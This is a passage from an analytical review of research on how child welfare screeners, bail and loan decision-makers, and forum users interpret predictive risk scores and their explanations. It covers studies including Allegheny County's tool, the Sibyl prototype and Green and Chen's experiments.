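The clear misunderstandings in the interviews concern the score's inputs. Kawakami and colleagues found that most workers knew very little about how the tool worked, even after using it for years. Staff remembered some basic training on how to run it, and one screener asked the interviewer what information the score used. The county publishes documentation of the model for outsiders but gives its own staff little detail, because it fears they would adjust what they enter to get the score they want.

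Workers therefore taught themselves. They bet on the score before running it, discussed surprising results with coworkers, and ran the same report with and without a relative included to see what changed. Many of their resulting beliefs were partly right.

| What some or many workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Earlier reports raise the score | They did |
| Younger alleged victims score higher | Largely true |
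| More people on a report raise the score | True for parents, alleged victims and alleged perpetrators, but more children lowered it |
| The current allegation has little or no effect | Its broad type had counted since 2018, though its details did not |
| Receiving welfare raises the score | The second version did not use welfare records, though it used other records that may be associated with poverty |

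One screener told the researchers that allegations had no effect on the score, then added new ones to an existing case and saw it rise. A supervisor saw a score fall from 14 to 7 between runs, with no apparent change in the information. After experiences like these, some staff thought the tool was unreliable.

Workers discounted a score when they thought they knew which inputs had raised it. For example, if feuding parents have reported each other six times, the reports are weak evidence that the child is in danger. They might still help predict placement, since each report gives the county another occasion to get involved. A screener who discounts the score for this reason may be making a good decision about safety, but has not shown that the prediction of placement was wrong.

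Eight of the thirteen workers wanted to know more about which factors the tool used and how it weighted them. One asked for the three biggest influences on each score, and another wanted to take items out and see what happened. These requests for explanations of the inputs are understandable, given how little the county had told staff, but a list of influences would not have addressed the objection of screeners who thought placement was the wrong thing to predict.

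### What workers did with the score

Most workers described the score as a minor influence. One called it a nudge, and some said it never changed their decisions. But the researchers watched one screener, who could not recall ever changing a recommendation because of the tool, switch from screening out to screening in. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it", although the score, while high, was below the level that makes an investigation the default.

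Kawakami and colleagues trace this sense of obligation partly to the county's monitoring of overrides. At monthly meetings, an internal analytics team discussed how often staff had overridden mandatory screen-ins. Nobody knew of an official limit, but workers felt they had exceeded one in some months. One supervisor said, "you don't want to be accused of not using the tool". Staff also had to explain overrides in writing, which they found tedious, and they doubted that anyone would use the explanations. Even so, supervisors screened out 21 percent of the children with a mandatory label in the first two years, by Cheng and colleagues' original count.

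Workers gave the score more weight when they were unsure. All four supervisors and four of the nine screeners said that it helped in uncertain cases, such as reports of physical discipline. One screener found it useful for reports of dirty houses, where a danger to the child could be hard to separate from a judgment about how other people live.

Scores in the middle of the scale were the least useful to staff, who found scores of about 10 to 14 hard to interpret and generally set them aside. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, found the same habit in verbatim transcripts of caseworkers' discussions, in which people disregarded middling scores and attended to extreme ones. Transcripts are stronger evidence than interviews on this point because they record what people said while they were deciding.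 The reason is less certain. Workers may ignore middling scores because they learn little from them that they did not expect. In Allegheny County, though, the medium band also comes with no implied recommendation, so staff may have ignored it because nobody had told them what to do with it.

The fieldwork cannot show whether a clearer display would have changed any of these decisions, because everyone in the office used the same tool and nobody compared its display with another. The screener who felt obliged to follow a high score would probably have felt obliged even if the screen had stated the chance of placement. A supervisor who used a score of 16 to settle a doubtful case might have given it less weight if they had learned how many children with that score stay at home.

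### What disagreement with the score added up to

Cheng and colleagues also used county records to see what happened when staff and score disagreed, comparing actual decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child who scored 15 or more. Allegheny County then recommended different ways of identifying children and excluding families with open cases, and sent the group new data. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) reran the whole analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The number of child-referrals analyzed fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

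| | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff before the tool, January 2015 to July 2016 | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Staff with the tool, August 2016 to May 2018 | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Score alone, same period | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

Staff therefore produced a much smaller racial gap than the score alone would have. Part of the difference in percentage points could arise because following the score alone would have meant investigating about 59 percent of these children, compared with the 47 percent that staff chose. But the gap was also smaller as a ratio. Staff screened in Black children 1.16 times as often as white children, while the score alone would have done so 1.36 times as often.

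In interviews, most workers thought the tool over-scored families with long histories in public agencies, and they disregarded scores that seemed to come from such histories. Black families have more of this history on average, so disregarding those scores would narrow the racial gap even if the worker never thought about race. This mechanism is plausible, but the workers explained their reasoning in 2021, about three years after the decisions and with a newer version of the tool in front of them.

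Disagreeing with a score can also increase racial inequality. Cheng and colleagues cite a study by Albright of judges who set bail with the help of a risk score. When the judges departed from its recommendations, they made their decisions more racially unequal than the recommendations alone, and more unequal than judges' decisions had been before the tool was introduced.

The revised figures also weaken one sign that the Allegheny tool had reduced disparities. In the original analysis, the gap fell from 11.3 points before the tool to 9 after it, but in the revised analysis it fell by less than a point. Neither comparison can isolate the tool's effect, because the county introduced it for all such decisions at once while other policies were changing.

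The Colorado trial avoids this problem by randomization. Grimon and Mills found that access to a closely related score reduced racial disproportionality in investigations of low-scoring children. They suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-scoring children instead of relying on a stereotype. If so, workers were using the score band as a benchmark, which they could do without thinking about the exact event the score predicts. Grimon and Mills add that the result may differ where the families or the workers' beliefs are different.

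The claim about accuracy changed most. Cheng and colleagues had reported that the score alone would have been right for 51.0 percent of children, compared with 46.5 percent for staff who used it. With the new data, the figures were 48.4 percent for the score and 50.4 percent for staff. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could not tell from their analyses which was more accurate.

Better data would not fully settle the matter, because the calculation uses much the same outcomes as the tool. It counts a decision to investigate as correct only if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. Stapleton and colleagues compare such scoring to judging players at a game they are "not actually playing". For example, a screener might send an investigator to a home with no food. If the county arranges help, the child stays with the family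 and nobody calls again, the calculation counts the decision to investigate as a mistake.

### Beyond the child welfare hotline

Other fields offer less direct evidence about what workers take a score to mean. *Sociotechnical Challenges of Machine Learning in Healthcare and Social Welfare* (Reinmund, Kunze and Jirotka, 2026) reports a study of an English organization that was introducing a predictive tool into a program to prevent falls among older people. Between December 2022 and May 2023, the team spent more than 100 hours observing and held 53 interviews. They then reviewed 22 long-term studies of similar tools, ran workshops with 15 practitioners, and identified eleven challenges.

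One of these is "mismatched objectives", in which the user's goal differs from what the tool predicts, so the user relies on it selectively or inconsistently. The example comes from child welfare, where workers focus on immediate danger while a tool predicts long-term risk. The term is therefore a general name for the Allegheny problem, but the example does not show that the same mismatch occurred in the falls program. The interviews were with data scientists, project managers, consultants and service administrators, so they could not have revealed much about frontline users.

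Reinmund and colleagues attribute such mismatches to how organizations choose the target. Organizations often settle it early, based on managers' priorities such as long-term savings, and the people with authority over the choice may be far from the point of care. The Allegheny developers had a different reason for using a long horizon, which was to complement what screeners already did, but the people who would use the score were still given a target that many of them would not have chosen.

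Kawakami and colleagues mention a similar disagreement in job placement services, where Holten Møller and co-authors held design workshops with caseworkers and data scientists. The data scientists focused on predicting long-term unemployment, while the caseworkers wanted fundamentally different kinds of support. The caseworkers could object while the tool was still a proposal, whereas the Allegheny screeners were describing one that had been in use for five years.

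In hospitals the difficulty can be more basic. Reinmund and colleagues cite a study by Lebovitz and co-authors in which radiologists received little information about their software's predictions and struggled when a prediction differed from their own reading of a scan. Without that information, it is hard to tell whether the software has made an error or is responding to something the radiologist has missed. Reinmund and colleagues also cite a study in which clinicians rarely received computer-generated medical histories because overworked nurses could not print and deliver them.

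The falls program produced a different misreading. Staff wanted to prevent falls, so they looked at which facts had contributed most to the predictions and tried to work out from them which services to recommend. But the tool's developers had selected those facts because they helped to predict falls, and staff found that services could not change them. A person's age, for example, may help to predict a fall, but care workers can't change it.

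## Design studies in which users tried explanations of a score

One Allegheny worker wanted to see the three biggest influences on each score, which the county's tool did not show. Zytek and colleagues at MIT built a tool called Sibyl for child welfare screeners in Colorado. It included a display of the biggest influences on a score, along with four other displays, and the researchers asked the screeners which ones helped. Sibyl was an early prototype, published in 2021, so its screens are a poor guide to what designers can build now. But it gave the same screeners one display that explained a score's inputs and another that showed how many children with that score had been removed from home.

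The researchers worked with Larimer County, which was using a decision aid of this type in 2024, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services. The model had the same target and 1–20 scale as Douglas County's and used 461 facts about each referral.

### Seven reasons a score can be hard to use

Before they met any screeners, the researchers reviewed 55 papers on machine learning and explanation. From these they drew up a list of seven problems that make predictions hard to use, with possible remedies.

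| Problem | Proposed remedies |
|---|---|
| Users don't trust the model | Explanations of the whole model or of single predictions, accuracy figures, past predictions and their results |
| Users can't reconcile a disagreement with the model | Explanations of single predictions |
| The consequences of acting are unclear | Cost-benefit analysis, past predictions and their results |
| Accountability is lacking | Explanations of single predictions, accuracy figures |
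| Users have ethical concerns, such as bias | Explanations of the whole model or of single predictions, fairness measures, past predictions and their results |
| The prediction target is unclear | Cost-benefit analysis, further analysis of the target's impact |
| The prediction target is unhelpful | Training the model again on a new target |

Zytek and colleagues use "cost-benefit analysis" to mean telling users what results to expect, alongside the prediction itself. For a hotline team, this might include how many children with a given score later enter foster care and how much an investigation is likely to help. They list explanations of a single prediction, meaning explanations of its inputs, as a remedy for four of the seven problems, but not for either problem with the target.

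### The team that did not know enough about the score

In December 2019 the researchers spent two days watching Larimer County teams work without the model. A team spent five to ten minutes on each report and discussed the decision only in the last minute or two. Teams spent much of the time weighing "risk factors", which make abuse more likely, against "protective factors", which make it less likely. For example, a child's very young age is a risk factor, and a mother's efforts to keep an aggressive partner away from her children are a protective factor.

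The researchers then held a simulated review by video with 19 social workers and supervisors in three teams. Each team decided seven to nine of the county's past cases, using the usual information plus the model's score. Afterwards the researchers asked the teams how they had used each score, whether it matched their expectations and how it had affected their decisions.

All three teams had reservations. One was surprised by how low a score was but did not reconsider its decision, and it said it knew too little about what the score meant to use it accurately. Another said a high score had made it look again at the family's history.

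Zytek and colleagues count this remark as evidence of an unclear target, but it is ambiguous. The team may not have known that the score predicted removal, or may have known this but not how likely removal was at a score of 16. It may also have known both and still been unsure what to do about a child with a 14 percent chance of entering foster care. This last reading best fits the researchers' own account, which traces the confusion to the score not recommending a decision. The team also wished it knew "how we got to the score", which is a request for an explanation of the inputs. Asking the team what a 16 predicted would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

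The researchers next asked all 19 staff what else they would like to see beside a score, and suggested options such as the relative importance of different facts, answers to what-if questions and comparisons with past cases. The staff were confident that they wanted to know why the model made its predictions. They probably did want this, since Allegheny workers asked for much the same thing. But the suggestions the paper mentions don't include a plain statement of how often removal followed a given score, and people are less likely to ask for something nobody has described to them.

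Some staff also wanted to know what could change about a child to reduce the risk. The model could not provide this information, because it had learned which facts tend to accompany removal, and changing such a fact does not necessarily make removal less likely. The staff of the English falls program had hoped for similar guidance from their tool.

### Five displays, three of them meant to clarify the target

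Zytek and colleagues designed five displays and stated in advance which problems each might solve.

| Display | What it shows | How it was meant to clarify the target |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | How much each fact raised or lowered this child's score | By translating the score into a concrete list of factors |
| Sandbox | How the score would change if some facts were different | No such aim |
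| Similar Cases | What happened to past families with similar facts | No such aim |
| Global Factor Importance | Which facts matter most to the model in general | By translating the score into a concrete list of factors |
| Factor Distributions | The percentage of children with a chosen score who were removed, and the facts typical of those children | By relating the score to removals |

Two of the three displays meant to clarify the target therefore explain inputs. The bars in Case-Specific Details come from a method called SHAP, which divides a prediction among the facts that went into it. For a model that adds up weighted facts, if the facts are treated as independent, the contribution of each fact is

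contribution = w × (x − x̄)

where w is the fact's weight, x is its value for this child and x̄ is its average among referred children. Suppose earlier referrals have a weight of 0.2 and the average child has four. A child with three gets a contribution of 0.2 × (3 − 4) = −0.2, so three earlier reports *lower* the score. Zewe (2021), in *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, reports Zytek's concern that a screener who saw a bar like this might stop trusting a model that was working correctly.

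The formula also shows why the bars explain the target poorly. Removal and the two-year window affect the bars only through the weights, which a screener never sees.

The labels may have made this worse. In machine learning, a "positive" contribution raises the prediction, but screeners see a higher risk score as bad. The designers therefore borrowed the screeners' own terms, "risk factors" and "protective factors". Screeners use those terms for facts that bear on abuse, whereas Sibyl used them for facts that raised or lowered the predicted chance of removal. One participant noticed that missing birth dates for two parents had produced a large bar on the protective side, "which I can't imagine is protective". Missing birth dates don't protect a child, though they might be associated with fewer removals for some reason to do with record-keeping. A label such as "removal was less common in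 past cases like this" would have been clumsier, but screeners would have been less likely to misread it.

Zytek and colleagues describe a related tension between an explanation's *fidelity* (how well it describes the model) and its *accuracy* (how well it describes the world). Their users mostly wanted accuracy, meaning information about the case in front of them, in their own vocabulary. Simplifying the language is usually harmless, as when the final version replaced "child has siblings: false" with "child does not have siblings". But it can do harm when the familiar word refers to the construct but the model predicts a proxy for it.

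Factor Distributions was the only display that explained the target directly. The user picked a score and saw what percentage of children with that score had been removed. Screeners thought the display contained too much information for live decisions but might be useful for training and for finding gaps in services. They thought Global Factor Importance might also be useful for training. They worried that Similar Cases would encourage people to decide a new case by its resemblance to an old one, so the researchers left it out of the formal tests.

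### What users marked as helpful

The researchers tested the other four displays first on 12 data or social scientists with no experience of child welfare screening, then on 13 screeners. Participants watched a short video about Sibyl and received seven case descriptions with scores. For each case they decided whether to screen the report in, rated their confidence and their trust in the prediction, and marked any explanations they found helpful. The scientists completed 75 analyses and the screeners 73, so some cases evidently went unfinished.

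| Display | Screeners marked it helpful | Non-experts marked it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | 91.8% of analyses | 90.7% |
| Factor Distributions | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Global Factor Importance | 0% | 0% |

These percentages count analyses rather than people. The 13 screeners marked Case-Specific Details as useful in about 67 of their 73 analyses, and a screener who liked it could count up to seven times. Zewe's article for MIT News instead says that more than 90 percent of the *screeners* found it useful. Still, the gap between the displays is so large that counting people would be unlikely to reverse it.

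Screeners clearly liked the bars, but it is less clear that they had little use for the removal percentages. The bars were on Case-Specific Details, the page that opened by default. The removal percentage was on another page, with charts of the facts typical of children at each score, and the model used more than 400 facts. The complaint about too much information could easily have been about those charts, in which case it is weak evidence about whether a single percentage next to the score would be useful.

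The measure also favored explanations that change from case to case. The bars differ for every child, but the percentage of children removed at a score of 16 is the same for every child who scores 16, so a screener who has learned it has no reason to look it up again. A screener who found the removal percentages very useful on the first case might mark them once and the bars seven times. Zytek and colleagues similarly suggest that displays about the model as a whole may be more helpful before screening begins.

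If so, training may be a better place to explain the target than a crowded page during a meeting. In Allegheny County, according to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), researchers began involving hotline workers in designing training materials after finding that staff were concerned with different risks, over different periods, from those the model predicted. The percentage could also be moved to the main screen, but the Colorado trial tool displayed it there and workers still seem to have talked only about the 1–20 score.

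### What the ratings did not measure

In the user study, the researchers asked participants how much they trusted the score, how much it had affected their decision and which explanations had helped, but not what the score predicted. A participant who believed that it measured the chance of abuse could have answered every question sincerely and given Sibyl the highest ratings.

The study also had no control group. Every participant had the explanations, so the study can't show whether the bars changed how people understood, trusted or used the score. When participants explained what made them trust a prediction more or less, the most common reason for trusting it was that the score agreed with the screener's own view, which came up in 10 answers. A screener could trust the score for this reason and still misunderstand what it predicts. If she thinks it measures danger, she will trust it most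 when it matches the danger she perceives.

One screener's answer about low trust suggests that they may have taken the score to predict abuse rather than removal. The screener thought the score seemed high when there was "no proof child is at any risk of abuse". But a family's history could make removal likely without such proof, as with the truant teenagers in Allegheny. The screener wrote this with the bars available. One comment doesn't show how common the confusion was, but it is what one would expect if the favorite display left unclear what the score predicts.

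Users can rely on a model out of ignorance as well as understanding. The non-experts said they had used the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4 percent of cases, compared with 15.6 percent for the screeners. One non-expert deferred to it completely after failing to understand a case description.

Zytek and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not show whether Sibyl improved decisions. To protect privacy, they had combined real callers' accounts with computer-generated facts about the families, so there were no real outcomes to compare with the decisions. In two answers, participants also complained of confusing information, in one case because the facts in the tool did not match the referral. Zewe reports that the team planned a quantitative study of Sibyl's effects on real decisions. Grimon and Mills did measure outcomes in the later Colorado trial, and found that access to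 the score reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29 percent. But they compared workers who had the score with workers who did not, so their result cannot show which explanation of the score works best.

### The problem the researchers ruled out

Zytek and colleagues concluded that three of their seven problems, including an unhelpful target, did not arise in Larimer County. Their reason was that the model "has been developed specifically to provide relevant information". This describes what the developers intended but doesn't show that they succeeded, and Vaithianathan, who led the development, was a co-author of the paper. Screeners in Allegheny disputed that a model with the same target provided relevant information.

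The developers had some evidence that the score could add something to staff's judgment. In a feasibility study for the sister tool in Douglas County, the Centre for Social Data Analytics (2020) scored referrals that staff had already decided. Staff had screened out a large proportion of the children with the highest scores and screened in a large proportion of those with the lowest. This could mean that staff were missing risks that the model detected, or that they were looking for something other than likely removal, as the Allegheny records suggest screeners did there. These explanations have opposite implications for whether removal is a helpful target to predict.

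Some comments in Sibyl's user study also suggest that the model's prediction target was unhelpful. Asked why they had trusted a prediction less, one screener wrote, "This is a case for law enforcement, not CPS" (child protective services). Another thought that staff might already have dealt with the problem in an open case. Zytek and colleagues classify these as cases where the model had overlooked an important factor. But adding that factor would only improve the model's forecast of removal, and the screeners had to decide whether a new visit from their agency was the right response.

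The researchers had ruled out an unhelpful prediction target as the cause of the problem, so the only kind of solution left to test was a better display.

### Letting people ask the questions

In *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), participants chose what they wanted explained, whereas the Sibyl team had made that choice for its users. The 24 participants had little or no experience with AI, and each considered one of two systems. One was a wristband that detects falls among older people. The other predicted job-seekers' chances of finding work in Austria in the short and long term, so that counselors could decide what support to offer. Its developers worked on it from 2015, but the employment agency put it on hold in 2021 over privacy objections and never used it on real clients.

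Participants were people such systems might affect, including job-seekers, employment counselors, retirees and care workers. They imagined voting in a referendum on whether to adopt the system and had 15 minutes to ask a researcher anything they liked. They then had another 15 minutes with a list of sample questions from AI practitioners.

Participants asked 388 questions. Nearly half concerned the technical details of the system, including 31 about which facts it used, and participants thought of most of those 31 without the list. They resembled the Colorado screeners in this respect, but they also asked 18 questions about why anyone wanted to introduce the system and 9 about what would happen if it were introduced. The question in the resulting catalog that comes closest to asking about the prediction target is "What kind of output does the system give?" Someone could correctly answer that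 question about Sibyl with "a number from 1 to 20" and still not say what the number predicts.

One counselor objected to the use of the employment score and voted against it, complaining that it ignored whether a person could continue in the same line of work or needed a new career. A clearer explanation of the client's chance of finding a job would not have addressed this objection.

Schmude and colleagues also asked participants to rate their own understanding before and after the explanations. Of the 23 who answered both times, four gave a higher rating afterwards, six gave a lower one and the rest did not change. Nine became more confident in their decision. The ratings are weak evidence of understanding. One retiree explained a high rating by saying that the media often discussed artificial intelligence late at night, when the retiree could not sleep. A job-seeker whose rating fell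 sharply said, "Because we talked, I realized that I don't understand it." That person may have learned more than people whose ratings stayed high. The ratings of trust and helpfulness in the Sibyl study have a similar weakness, because users judge an explanation without knowing what they have misunderstood.

Letting people ask questions has its own weakness, because they may not know what to ask. Several participants felt that they were missing something but could not say what. A screener who is certain that a score measures danger has no reason to ask what it predicts. Schmude and colleagues suggest that a generative AI system could answer users' questions, though they warn that novices would be unable to spot any wrong answers it might give. Even an accurate system would not correct a misreading that the user never asked about, unless it stated what the score predicts without being asked.

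### When a bare number goes wrong

*Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure* (Krsek, Ritter and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which people did misread a number. The number, k, comes from a proposed tool that scans a draft post for an online forum and estimates how many people its personal details could describe. A post that reveals only that its author is a woman in the United States has a k of about 170 million, and adding that she plays tennis reduces it to about 11 million. A *smaller* k therefore means a greater risk that someone will identify her. Users of k, like users of a child welfare score, have to work out what the number means for their decision, but only the child welfare score is a forecast learned from recorded outcomes.

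The researchers showed 44 Reddit users comic strips in which a character wants to post about something sensitive, such as harassment by a former partner, and runs the draft through the tool. Each participant saw three of five designs and described in writing how the character would understand the result and what would happen next, for a total of 132 responses.

| Design | What the character sees |
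|---|---|
| Raw score | The value of k |
| Meter | The same information on a scale from low to high risk |
| Simple level | "Low", "moderate" or "high" risk |
| Risk by threat | Separate risks from, for example, people or organizations the author knows |
| Risk by detail | How much each personal detail adds to the risk |

In 34 responses the character struggled to interpret the estimate, for example because it was too technical or didn't make clear whether the number meant high or low risk. Seven participants misread the risk themselves. One thought a k of 100 meant that the post was 100 percent certain to identify its author, and another thought it was the highest possible risk score. Both read the scale backwards, since a k of 100 is safer than a k of 20.

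A third participant saw a k of 20, took it to mean a 1-in-20 chance of being identified, and imagined the character feeling relieved. According to Krsek and colleagues, it meant that the character was one of 20 people who fit the description. The comic's wording may have contributed to the misunderstanding. The participant quoted it as saying that the details matched "only 1 in every 20 people worldwide", which would be about 400 million people, so relief was a sensible reaction if the quote is accurate.

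All the misreadings of the output involved the three designs with numbers (the raw score, the meter and risk by detail). No one misread the simple level, but it left people wondering why a post was risky and what to change. Across all designs, 41 responses described characters who felt the estimate did not help them deal with the risk. In 25, the character decided not to post, deleted the post or left Reddit.

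Participants nevertheless rated every design as quite helpful on average, with no significant difference between the designs they had misread and the others. Of those who saw risk by detail, 46 percent ranked it first, compared with 12 percent for the raw score, although the differences in preference were not statistically significant. Like Sibyl's bars, risk by detail showed how much each input contributed to the score. It was the most popular design but also one of the three that people misread, which is a good reason not to treat the 91.8 percent in the Sibyl study as evidence that screeners understood the score.

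Krsek and colleagues recommend replacing "k=20" with a sentence saying that the details could narrow the author's identity to 20 people, which is a moderate privacy risk. This would probably prevent the misreadings above, but they did not test it. The number might still not help some users. A woman who fears a former partner wants to know whether he will recognize her, and he may need only one familiar detail, even if the post could describe thousands of strangers. The design that separated risks by threat was meant to address this, but one participant thought characters would find categories such as "People You Know" too abstract to apply to their own post.

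Participants were writing about fictional characters, so the study cannot show how often people would misread k when deciding whether to publish a post of their own. The seven misreadings are only those that appeared in the stories, and other participants may have misread k without revealing it in what they wrote.

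## Experiments on decisions made with a score that covers part of the goal

Unlike Sibyl's user study, many experiments compare decisions made with and without a score or an explanation, but they usually use tasks with known correct answers. Guerdan and colleagues reviewed 72 experiments on decisions made with predictions, mostly published between 2018 and 2022. In 66 of them, the researchers treated the recorded outcome as what participants should care about, and assumed that participants and the model had the same information and that decisions did not affect outcomes.

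These assumptions are harmless for some tasks. In one of the 66 studies, people estimated the number of jellybeans in a picture with help from an algorithm. Their only goal was to match the true number, which their guesses could not change. But that study's findings may not hold at a child welfare hotline, where none of the three assumptions is true.

The other six experiments each relaxed one assumption. Two gave people information about house prices that the model lacked, one dealt with disputed labels for toxic comments, and one with skewed selection in hiring. The last two concerned court decisions in which risk was only one consideration. None of the 72 varied the effect of intervening or examined several problems together.

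Guerdan and colleagues also found no experiment on how to separate justified doubt about a misaligned model from *algorithm aversion*, a general distrust of algorithms. A screener who overrides a score because it predicts the wrong outcome looks the same in the data as one who distrusts algorithms in general.

The review appeared in 2023, and at least some later work still uses tasks with known answers. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), for example, reports an experiment on tutoring decisions that counts accepting an incorrect suggestion as over-reliance. This one example doesn't show whether other researchers have since filled the gap.

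### Bail and loan decisions with and without a score

One of the two court experiments tested whether a score changes how much people care about risk, as well as how much risk they see. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, analyzed responses from 2,140 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks. About half considered whether to release or detain criminal defendants before trial, and the rest whether to approve government loans for home improvements.

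Both decisions involve more than risk. A court wants defendants to return for trial and commit no crimes in the meantime, but detaining them takes away their liberty and makes it harder for them to prepare a defense. A government lender wants its money back, but it also wants to help people whom banks turn away. Green and Chen explained these considerations to participants in a tutorial and tested their comprehension before letting them continue.

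The risk scores came from models trained on data from 47,141 felony defendants and 45,218 home improvement loans. The pretrial model predicted whether a released defendant would miss court or be arrested before trial, and the loan model predicted default. Participants who were given a score saw it as a percentage, in steps of 10, with no recommended decision. The tutorial told them what the model predicted, what data it was trained on and how accurate it was. These participants had much of the explanation of the target that Allegheny's screeners lacked.

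In each setting, Green and Chen showed the score to a randomly chosen half of the participants. They also randomly assigned about three-quarters of participants to make 30 decisions each and the rest to predict the risk in 40 cases each. They did not ask anyone to do both, because asking for a risk estimate would have drawn attention to risk.

Green and Chen therefore had no direct measure of how risky the decision-makers thought each person was. Instead, they used the average prediction for the same person from participants who predicted risk in the same score condition. If predictors who saw the score put a defendant's risk at 40 percent on average, Green and Chen assumed that decision-makers who saw it also perceived a 40 percent risk.

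They then fitted this equation, which also allowed for differences between participants and between cases:

log odds of detention = a + b·r + c·s + d·r·s

Here r is perceived risk in units of 10 percentage points, and s is 1 if the participant saw the score and 0 otherwise. If the score changes only people's estimates of risk, c and d should both be zero, because people who perceive the same risk will make the same decisions whether or not they saw the score. A positive c means that seeing the score makes people harsher at every level of perceived risk. A positive d means that seeing the score makes each increase in perceived risk affect their decisions more.

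### The score changed the weight on risk

Participants who saw the score made better predictions in both settings. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the average quality of predictions rose from 0.72 to 0.75 for defendants and from 0.75 to 0.83 for loan applicants. But people who apparently perceived the same risk made different decisions depending on whether they had seen a score.

| Perceived risk | Detained, no score | Detained, score shown | Loan rejected, no score | Loan rejected, score shown |
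|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17.7% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 10.8% |
| 30% | 28.1% | 21.8% | 8.7% | 18.8% |
| 40% | 41.6% | 39.8% | 14.7% | 30.7% |
| 60% | 70.2% | 78.8% | 36.3% | 61.6% |

The score made decisions about defendants depend more strongly on risk. Each additional 10 points of perceived risk multiplied the odds of detention by 1.82 without the score and by 2.39 with it. As a result, low-risk defendants fared better and high-risk defendants fared worse. For loan applicants, the score roughly doubled the odds of rejection at every level of risk. Green and Chen do not know why the two settings differed. They suggest that people may already think of bail in terms of risk, so the score strengthened that habit, whereas it may have made risk a new concern in loan decisions.

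The pretrial score reduced detention overall, from 44.5 to 42.1 percent, but it helped white defendants more. Green and Chen report that the gap between Black and white detention rates grew from 8.8 to 10.4 percentage points. The gap calculated from their averages across individual defendants rose less, from 9.0 to 9.6 points.

Those figures combine two effects, because the score changed both participants' predictions of risk and how much weight they gave it. To separate the effects, Green and Chen used models of participants' behavior to simulate decisions about 4,375 other defendants. In the simulation, the racial gap was 5.6 points when the score changed only perceived risk and 7.5 points when it also changed the weight on risk. This 1.9-point increase is the paper's headline result, and it comes from the simulation, not from a direct comparison of participants' decisions.

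In the simulation, changing the weight on risk reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants. The gap widened because Black defendants had higher recorded risk on average, so fewer of them benefited from leniency toward low-risk defendants. Part of that difference in recorded risk may reflect policing, since the model counts arrests.

The result was starker in the loan simulation, where better risk estimates alone would have cut rejections from 22.2 to 14.9 percent, but the change in weight raised them to 23.2 percent. In the experiment itself, rejections hardly changed (22.1 percent without the score and 23.1 percent with it), although predicted risk had fallen by 14 points.

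### How a better prediction can lead to a worse decision

In Green and Chen's model, a participant who sees no score and estimates an applicant's chance of default at 40 percent has a 14.7 percent chance of rejecting the applicant. Suppose a similar participant sees the score and, because of it, estimates 30 percent instead, which is more accurate and more favorable to the applicant. The chance of rejection is still higher, at 18.8 percent.

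An invented bail case shows why this can make a decision worse by the judge's own standards. A judge thinks that a violation of release does twice as much harm as detaining a defendant, and that detention does the same harm whether or not the defendant would have violated release. If detention prevents every violation, she should detain a defendant when

risk × 2 > 1

which means when the risk is above 50 percent. She guesses that a particular defendant has a 30 percent risk and releases him. A score then tells her correctly that the risk is 35 percent. This is still well below her threshold, but seeing a number for risk, and none for liberty, leads her to treat a violation as four times as harmful as detention. Her threshold falls to 25 percent, so she detains him. Her prediction has improved, but her decision now conflicts with the values she started with.

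This error arises because the score leaves out the harm of detention, not because the proxy is poor. Guerdan and colleagues call such omissions *omitted payoffs*. A clearer explanation of the target would not add that harm to the information the judge sees, although it might remind the judge that something is missing.

Whether giving risk more weight makes decisions worse depends on how much weight it should have had. A court that had been ignoring real danger might welcome the change. Green and Chen object mainly that installing a tool could shift policy as a side effect, without anyone choosing the shift or debating it publicly. Participants did not seem to notice the shift. Those who had seen the score expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than those who had not.

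The results have other possible explanations because predictors and decision-makers were different people. Without a score, predictors put the average chance of default at 38.5 percent, although only 15.3 percent of the applicants they saw had defaulted. With a score, they put it at 24.3 percent. They may mainly have learned from the score what size of number to write down. A decision-maker who thinks "this one looks fairly safe" may have no number in mind, and would then have no reason to approve more loans after learning that typical default rates are low. Under Green and Chen's method, this would count as risk aversion.

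They reject the idea that decision-makers perceived different risks from predictors, because almost half of the applicants whose predicted risk fell were more likely to be rejected when the score was present. They find it implausible that the same score would raise some of these applicants' chances of rejection and lower others'. But a nearly even split would also be expected if decisions scarcely responded to the general fall in predictions. Decisions did respond somewhat to the score, since the applicants whose predicted risk fell most tended to do better than the others.

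This explanation works less well for bail, where average predicted risk fell by less than 2 points. The score may instead have brought participants' bail estimates closer together. The average prediction would then have been closer to what each participant thought, which could make decisions look more sensitive to risk even if nobody's priorities had changed. The experiment is good evidence that people's decisions do not simply follow their improved predictions, but weaker evidence that the score changed their priorities.

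### When a disagreement counts as an error

Green and Chen put "accuracy" in quotation marks when they apply it to decisions, because someone may reasonably release a defendant who later misses court. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) go further, arguing in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers can call a response flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one.

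In one of their examples, people see a weather forecast and decide whether to take an umbrella. Someone who takes one on a day that turns out dry may still have made the best choice, given a 40 percent chance of rain and a strong dislike of getting wet. The researcher therefore has to judge the choice by its expected result, using a scoring rule that participants know. Without such a rule, each participant has to guess how bad it is to get wet, and two people who choose differently may both be right because they are solving different problems.

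A well-defined problem therefore has several parts: the possible states of the world (rain or no rain), the actions available, the way the forecast relates to the weather, and the score for each action in each state. The best action is the one that maximizes

Σ q(θ) × S(a, θ)

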